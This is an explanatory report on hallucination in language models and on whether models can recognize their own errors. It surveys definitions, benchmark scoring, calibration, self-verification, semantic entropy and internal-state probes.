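# Hallucination in language models, and whether better self-knowledge can reduce it

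## What a hallucination is and how it is measured

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and their false statements sound just as fluent and confident as their true ones. The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) gives an example from October 2023, when ChatGPT told her an invented story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. It said that he stepped too close to the edge and lost his balance, that photographers captured the scene, and that he came out soaked and smiling, which endeared him to the public.

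Hallucination has persisted through several generations of models, and researchers disagree about why. One recent proposal is that models hallucinate because they lack metacognition, a term from psychology for being aware of one's own uncertainty and acting on it. A model with good metacognition might still lack the facts about Major and the pond, but it would mark the story as doubtful or decline to tell it. Whether that would solve the problem depends on how one defines and measures hallucination.

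### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token in accordance with these probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in light of the ones before it:

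P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of a question about a very rare fact: on which U.S. television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives one station a probability of 60% and two others 20% each. Someone who asks twice has a 56% chance of getting conflicting answers, and the model may state both confidently. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives about 82%, 9% and 9%. At a temperature near zero, the model picks the first station almost every time. The answers are now consistent, but the first station is no more likely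 to be correct.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. Text that states the capital of France nearly always gives Paris, so Paris ends up with a probability close to one. If a fact appeared only once in the training text, or never, the correct answer doesn't get such a high probability. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the facts a model can produce from its weights alone, without search or documents.

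The developer then post-trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, on human preferences between responses, and on rewards for succeeding at tasks. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens to which the model assigns a probability, and post-training can raise or lower that probability.

In its basic form, this procedure has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the world. The model could still hold information about which of its sentences are true. The computation behind each token is large and mostly opaque, and some of it may well track how firmly established a fact is.

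### Which errors count

Researchers distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, as the pond story does. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts a text the user supplied, for instance when a summary of a contract gives a different date from the contract. In that case the right answer is in the text, and the model has failed to read or copy it correctly. This report covers extrinsic hallucinations, mostly in the simplest setting, where a model without a search engine answers short factual questions that each have one clear answer.

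Even in that setting, two definitions are in use. Some researchers call every factual error a hallucination. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. For example, two models are asked how many million Btu a short ton of coal coke yields, and the reference answer is 24.8. One answers "28.0" and the other answers "possibly 28.0, but I'm not sure of the figure". Both answers are hallucinations under the broad definition, but only the first is under the narrow one.

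Under the broad definition, curing hallucination means building a model that makes no factual errors. The model would have to know everything people ask it, or decline every question it might get wrong, including many it would have answered correctly. Under the narrow definition, which counts only confident errors, it could also give doubtful answers and word them as doubtful. This is much easier to imagine, but it is also open to abuse. A model that added "I may be mistaken" to every sentence would make no confident errors, but users would not know which sentences to check. Yona and colleagues therefore require the hedge to reflect the model's own uncertainty about the particular answer. Their case for the narrow definition depends on whether models can meet that requirement.

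### An objection to the word

Three philosophers, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), object to the term "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, whereas a language model perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. They prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. The philosophers argue that a program that generates plausible text is indifferent to truth even if it has no mental states, because indifference only requires the absence of concern. They call this "soft" bullshit and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They also think the term "hallucination" leads engineers to try the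 wrong repairs, such as supplying better inputs to a system whose output was never an attempt to convey information.

Fisher accepts the comparison but finds a gap in it. Saying something ordinarily requires an intention, which is why pebbles that happen to spell "hi" on a beach are not a greeting. If a model has no intentions, it is not a speaker and can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. She therefore proposes a definition that fits mindless systems, under which a model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. Models can bullshit under this definition, but a developer could prevent it by building in a check.

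In November 2023 she gave ChatGPT the same prompt about Major again, and this time it replied that no such incident was on record. It seemed to her that the system had begun to check its output. Two conversations can't establish that, since sampling alone can produce different answers to the same prompt, and she leaves the cause open. Her definition is more useful than this example because it treats indifference to truth as something researchers can investigate in a given model, rather than something that follows from what a language model is. They can examine whether anything in the model's workings separates true claims from false ones before the answer appears.

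"Bullshit" is also impractical as a name for the errors researchers want to count, because Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply it to a model's true answers as well as its false ones. "Hallucination" can refer to the errors alone, as long as nobody takes it to imply perception.

### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. These counts are enough to calculate all the usual measures.

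| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 5% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 87.5% | 20% |
| Right minus wrong | per 100 questions | 25 | 40 |

Model A is better by accuracy, and B is better by attempted accuracy, hallucination rate and right minus wrong. Another common summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, and it puts them almost level, at 61.5% for A and 62.5% for B. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points, A scores 60 − 35*k* and B scores 50 − 10*k*, so the two are equal at *k* = 0.4. Someone brainstorming pub-quiz questions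 may set the penalty below that and prefer A, while a pharmacist would set it far above and prefer B.

The hallucination rate in the table follows AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that is now a standard reference for comparing models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough.

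The models get no documents or tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident and warned that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model then assigns each response one of four grades. On the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is close but not precise enough, and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect. If the model responds that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the response is graded as not attempted. That grade is only for responses that contain no answer, so read literally, the rule would make a hedged wrong figure such as "possibly 28.0" incorrect. AA-Omniscience therefore uses the broad definition, and a model can't improve its score by hedging its wrong answers.

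With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the scoring rules are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels one right answer (*k* = 1). A model that declined every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

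Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Scores on it are 2 points lower on average. Accuracy and hallucination rate are defined as before, but the index is now called Net Score. The best result was 4.8 at the 2025 launch and is 54 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

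The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not get right. Model A's rate is 87.5%, but only 35 of its 95 answers, or about 37%, are false. Real models can have similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%.

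The hallucination rate can mislead because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A third model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and never declined, would make as many false statements as model B, but its hallucination rate would be 100% against B's 20%. A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either. If model A tossed a coin to decide whether to give each of its 95 answers, it would on average be left with 30 right answers, 17.5 wrong ones and 52.5 refusals. Its hallucination rate would drop from 87.5% to 25%, although the coin carries no information about which answers were wrong. Its attempted accuracy would stay at 63.2%, but would rise if A declined mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

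### Calibration and discrimination

To test whether a model can pick out its own errors, researchers need a confidence score for each answer. Two properties of these scores are easy to confuse.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use a simple case to show that a calibrated model may not discriminate. A model attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because right and wrong answers get the same score. A user could not use the scores to discard only the wrong answers.

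Another model might also be right on 60 questions out of 100, but give a confidence of 90% on 50 of the questions and 30% on the other 50. If it gets 45 of the first 50 right and 15 of the second 50, it too is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are of some use. If it declines to answer whenever its confidence is 30%, its wrong answers fall from 40 to 5, though it also withholds 15 right answers.

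The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that is always 60% sure produces only ties, so it scores 0.5. The model with two levels of confidence scores about 0.81.

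AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model that gave 99% confidence to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one would have an AUROC of 1.0 but very poor calibration, because it would be nearly certain of all its errors. Its developer could still remove those errors by having the model decline to answer when its confidence is below 98.5%. Discrimination therefore matters most for deciding when to abstain, but a user who acts on an answer marked "98% sure" also needs calibration.

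Both properties belong to a particular score, and a single model can have several scores. The model can state a percentage in its answer, or researchers can read its token probabilities or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. One of these scores may separate right answers from wrong ones quite well even if the model words all its answers with equal confidence.

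## Asking models to judge their own answers, from 2022

The most direct way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using four models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. They mostly used the models straight after pretraining. Such models only continue text, so the researchers usually showed them several solved examples before each question.

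"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" began with multiple-choice tests. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options when they only had to answer with a letter. Calibration was worse in smaller models and improved with more examples in the prompt. Using letters also helped because a letter is a single token, whereas a model divides its probability for a free answer among all its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

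However, multiple choice only requires a model to compare options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. To use it correctly, a model has to judge that each of the other options is false, and catching its own errors requires the same ability.

### P(True): rating a proposed answer

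To test that ability, the researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer in a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". They did this for trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short Python programs and passages with a missing last word.

The 52-billion-weight model's answers were far more likely to be right when it gave them a P(True) above 50% than they were in general. This gap grew with model size, even though larger models also gave better answers, and errors in better answers are harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and that the ability to check improves faster than the ability to answer.

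Without examples, the scores were poorly calibrated. Typical answers got a P(True) near 50%, and nearly all arithmetic answers scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. Twenty solved examples made the scores reasonably calibrated but improved AUROC much less. The model seems to have learned from the examples how to use the scale, but not much more about which answers were wrong.

Another change, which helped more on short answers, was to show the model five answers it had sampled for the same question before asking it about one answer. For example, if the question is who was the third president of the United States, the model might see James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington before rating "James Monroe". It can then compare that answer with the alternatives and see which name it produces most often. The benefit was smaller for programs and mathematics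 problems, where answers are long.

### P(IK): predicting whether the model knows

P(True) requires an answer to rate, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would get it right. They called this predicted probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, which trained the model to give that question a score of about 67%. To produce the score, they attached an extra output to the model that gives a number instead of a next token.

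They trained one version on trivia questions only and another on four kinds of task, and tested both on new questions. Neither version's training included school mathematics problems. The table gives the results for the largest model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model usually gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

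| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

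On trivia, P(IK) separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't quite well, and it was very well calibrated. Training on trivia carried over only partly to other tasks. P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse because the scores were poorly calibrated. On the missing-word task, it gave almost every question a low score and did much worse than a constant prediction of 50% would have. Training on four tasks fixed most of these problems, and larger models generalized better than smaller ones, but AUROC on the unfamiliar mathematics problems still reached only 0.752.

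P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the score to 78%, although training had included no such articles. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), and wrong hints partly misled the model.

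A high AUROC does not prove that a model has self-knowledge, because it may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-weight models, A and B, on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions only it could answer and 41% to those only B could answer. Model B gave 48% to its own and 41% to A's. In a second test, they trained both models to predict what B knew. Model B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and model A reached 0.846. When both were trained to predict what A knew, there was no difference between them.

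So part of the score is specific to the model, but most of it seems to reflect how difficult a question is for models in general. The score is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but it is a weaker form of self-knowledge than the name "I know" suggests. The issue is still disputed, and one 2026 paper is titled *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*.

### Learning to state confidence in words

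P(True) and P(IK) are numbers that researchers read from a model's workings and ordinary users never see. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had shown two months earlier, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, that a model can learn to write its confidence after its answer. They sorted addition and subtraction problems into types, for example by the number of digits, and measured how often OpenAI's GPT-3 got each type right. If it got 19% of a type right, they trained it to write "Confidence: 19%" after its answers to problems of that type. This target is rough, because an easy problem can belong to a hard type.

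After training GPT-3 on about 10,000 such examples, they tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. One set of questions had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 was much better at these than at the training problems, so it had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. Its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than a constant guess (0.341) or the probability of the answer's own tokens (0.374). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

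The team also tried five words in place of percentages. Arbitrary first names, such as "john" and "sam", worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", which suggests that GPT-3 learned what each word stood for from the examples and made little use of its ordinary meaning. Putting fifty examples in the prompt, without any training, worked nearly as well as training on the full set. Lin and colleagues think that pretraining had already given GPT-3 internal features related to whether an answer is right, and that the examples only showed it how to report them.

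Arithmetic is a favourable case because much of the difficulty is visible in the question. A simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format came close to GPT-3 on one of the two test sets but did clearly worse on the other. A question about a television station's schedule contains fewer clues to its difficulty.

### Checking a draft with new questions

A confidence score can mark an answer as doubtful but can't correct it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check and rewrite its own drafts without a search engine. Their example is a draft answer to a user who asks for politicians born in New York City.

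1. The model drafts a list, which includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers them: Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new list that leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

In the simplest version, a single prompt covers the second and third steps. The draft is still in the model's context when it answers, and the model tends to repeat the draft's errors. Other versions leave the draft out of the third step, and the "factored" version also puts each question in its own prompt.

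The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, a model from Meta. On 56 list questions like the one about politicians, the best version reduced wrong names from 2.95 per answer to 0.68, a 77% drop, but it also reduced right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a 36% drop. On harder lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, the factored version removed about 62% of the false entries and hardly any true ones. For biographies, the method included an extra step that compared each new answer with the draft. The share of facts that an automated checker could confirm rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Unconfirmed facts therefore fell from about seven per biography to three and a half.

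The method works because the model answers the checking questions more accurately than the original one. Only about 17% of the names in its first lists were right, but it got about 70% of the individual checking questions right. This is probably because listing New York-born politicians requires the model to go from a birthplace to people, and famous names with a New York connection come up whether or not they fit. A question about where Clinton was born starts from the person, and many texts about her state the answer. Asking "Where was she born?" also works better than asking "Was she born in New York?", because a model tends to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

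A second look can therefore catch an error when the model has the right fact but failed to use it in the draft, though it helps much less when the fact is missing. If a model doesn't have the energy content of coal coke, asking it again can't verify its figure of 28.0. It may produce another number, which shows there is an error but not the right value, or it may repeat the first one and seem to confirm it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this as the main weakness of chain-of-verification in specialized fields such as engineering, and adds external documents for that reason. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that a commercial system with a search engine still did better than chain-of-verification on very rare facts.

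### Asking a model to correct its reasoning

Several studies from 2023 reported that models could also correct mistakes in reasoning when asked to review their work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to the experiments' software, which checked each answer against the answer key and stopped asking for corrections once the model was right. Because this rule kept the model from changing a correct answer, even random second guesses would have raised the score on a multiple-choice test.

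Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own answers without an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems had risen from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, and Llama 2's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62% to 36.5%. When GPT-3.5 changed a mathematics answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

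These drops are partly due to the prompt. Asking a model to look for problems can lead it to abandon a correct answer, and the wrong options in the common-sense test often look plausible. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the stronger models, changed its answers less often. With a more neutral prompt, reviewing its answers barely changed its accuracy, which went from 91.5% to 91% on mathematics and from 84% to 83.5% on common sense, a loss of one question out of 200 on each test.

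The contrast with chain-of-verification makes sense, because asking a model to review its solution doesn't give it an easier question. It has to find the faulty step with the same ability that failed to prevent it. Huang and colleagues got better results by asking for several independent answers and taking the majority. On the mathematics problems, the majority of nine answers was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% when copies of the model debated each other over nine responses. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes their conclusion. Huang and colleagues also tested models from 2023, which had not learned to check their work as they went.

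### Confidence stated on request

Today's chat models will state how confident they are when asked, without special training. Until recently, they mostly gave high numbers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Qwen2.5-Instruct, a model without extended reasoning, chose one of the top two levels for more than 80% of trivia questions, though it got only 72% right.

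The researchers compared such models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, considering alternatives and sometimes revising earlier steps. Each pair in the table shares an underlying model. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of right answers. Both tests consist of short factual questions, and NonambigQA is the harder.

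| Model | Extended reasoning | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | no | 12.9 | 0.769 | 29.7 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | yes | 4.2 | 0.782 | 19.5 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | no | 8.4 | 0.675 | 24.6 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | yes | 2.9 | 0.777 | 20.9 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | no | 13.0 | 0.749 | 30.2 | 0.721 |
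| EXAONE-Deep | yes | 10.4 | 0.763 | 28.8 | 0.743 |

Six reasoning models were compared with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the reasoning models have identical figures throughout the published tables, possibly because of a copying error. Without them, the count is 21 of 24. More correct answers don't fully explain the improvement, because GLM-Z1 answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than GLM-4 and still had better confidence scores.

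Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the way reasoning models work through alternatives. Calibration improved steadily over the chain of thought, and fell when they removed the parts where the model explored alternatives or reconsidered. Ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. Instructing them to reason about their own confidence helped much less. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models judged an answer better after seeing several others. In both cases the useful information came more from attempts at the question than from anything like introspection.

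Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), likewise advise giving a model enough computation before trusting its reported confidence. But more reasoning doesn't always make confidence more accurate. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) describes cases where a model's confidence in an option rose after it wrote out its reasoning, even though the reasoning had not helped it choose. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an argument for an option can make that option more probable even if the argument is bad. *Nudgeability* (2026) concludes that reasoning models follow confidence signals without tracking their own competence.

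The gains Yoon and colleagues measured were also uneven. Reasoning cut calibration error by more than half in two of the three pairs on TriviaQA, but AUROC rose only slightly except for GLM, which started low. On difficult non-mathematical exam questions, the reasoning models in the table had AUROCs between 0.537 and 0.572, barely above chance. Their Brier scores ran from 0.305 to 0.385, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored with 50% confidence in every answer. These were open models with 32 billion weights, current in early 2025, and much larger models may do better.

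Models therefore have usable information about which of their answers are right, and can report some of it when asked, but it may not be enough to remove hallucinations. Yona and colleagues found that the AUROC of confidence scores on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85, whichever method researchers use to obtain the scores. In their simulation, a model at the top of that range that initially gets 25% of its answers wrong has to withhold about 28% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%.

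## Detecting errors from repeated answers and internal states, from 2023

Researchers can look for errors by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree, or by reading the numbers the model computes while it answers. Neither method relies on the model's own report of its confidence, so both can reveal information about its errors that the model contains but doesn't output.

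### Semantic entropy

Agreement between answers is harder to measure than it sounds, because a model can word one answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compared meanings instead of wordings. Their method has three steps:

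1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c and compute the entropy over the groups:

Semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The standard version of the method calculates each group's probability from the token probabilities of the answers in it. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers that fall in each group. It works about as well and needs only the text of the answers, so it can also be used on models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

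Suppose a model answers the question about *To Serve and Protect* ten times, naming one station six times, a second station three times and a third station once. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers name the same station, the entropy is zero, even if the wording varies. If each answer names a different station, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer can set an entropy threshold above which the system declines to answer or warns the user.

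Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, life sciences and school mathematics. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered each set. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) (the model's rating of its own answer) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Semantic entropy performed consistently across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve in larger models.

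The method can also check longer texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little online coverage and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims that conflicted with the new answers were more likely to be false, and semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether they were true. But the grouping step can make mistakes. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged an error.

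Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". A single answer can sound certain even if the next nine answers would contradict it. Sampling exposes that uncertainty, but it requires running the model about ten times.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is designed to catch what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. But if a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it may give the same wrong answer every time. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, as do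 ten identical right ones, so no threshold can separate them. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only estimates the same distribution more precisely.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that confident errors also occur on facts a model knows. They used two sets of short factual questions and models with 7 to 27 billion weights. An error counted if it passed three checks:

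1. The model knows the fact. It gives the reference answer in all six attempts at the plain question, once with the most likely token at every step and five times at a temperature of 0.5.
2. It gets the question wrong when the prompt contains extra text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and Bob, the weaker one, answers.
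3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold, which the researchers set at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

In the published counts, the extra text caused errors on between 2% and just under 20% of the known questions, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold. This was true whether the researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, or by semantic entropy.

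Such confident errors can be rare as a share of all questions. With the child's prompt, Mistral got 691 known trivia questions wrong and 18,916 right. About 20% of its errors were above the threshold, or roughly 140 errors, which is 0.7% of the questions. But these errors would remain even if a model declined every question it was unsure of. They also weren't random, since Mistral's confident errors under the two prompts had a 28% overlap on the same trivia questions, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction-trained models were worse. In Mistral's instruction-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

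The true rate may be lower because the grading was strict. In one of the six examples Simhi and colleagues print, the model names Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She did in the remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played the role in the original series. In another, a model gives "species richness", the standard term for the number of species in an area, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Other examples are clear errors. Asked who published a Harry Potter novel, a model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99, although it had correctly named Scholastic when asked without the extra text. The story about Alice and Bob also gives a model some reason to answer as a weak student would, though the child's prompt does not.

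Simhi and colleagues excluded cases where a model has learned something false. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a wider category, "delusions", which covers all false answers in which a model has abnormally high confidence. It describes delusions as harder to eliminate than ordinary hallucinations because they persist despite contrary evidence.

### Reading a model's internal states

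Repeated answers only show what a model tends to produce, but its internal states might still differ between a confident right answer and a confident wrong one. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a hidden state or activation. Each layer recalculates these lists, and the last layer gives the probabilities of the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies each number *h* in the hidden state by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

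P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

To find the weights, researchers collect many of the model's answers, label each one right or wrong, and fit the formula to these examples. The language model itself doesn't change. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was similar, except that they retrained the model along with the extra output.

How well a probe detects errors depends on which token it reads. Most earlier probes read the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROCs for two of their four models. The first row uses only the lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer, without a probe.

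| Method | Mistral 7B: trivia | Mistral 7B: mathematics | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

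The probe at the end of the question did fairly well on trivia before the model had written anything, so the hidden states contain some information about whether the model can answer at all. But on trivia with Llama 3, the best probe was only slightly better than the token scores.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers from the hidden states of a single answer. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67. The second task is harder than telling right answers from wrong ones, because the probe also has to rule out other kinds of error. Still, the results indicate that repeated errors are harder to detect from hidden states than scattered ones,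 as they are with semantic entropy.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer, but barely changed where the model was already mostly right. The hidden states therefore contained information about the right answer that the model wasn't using.

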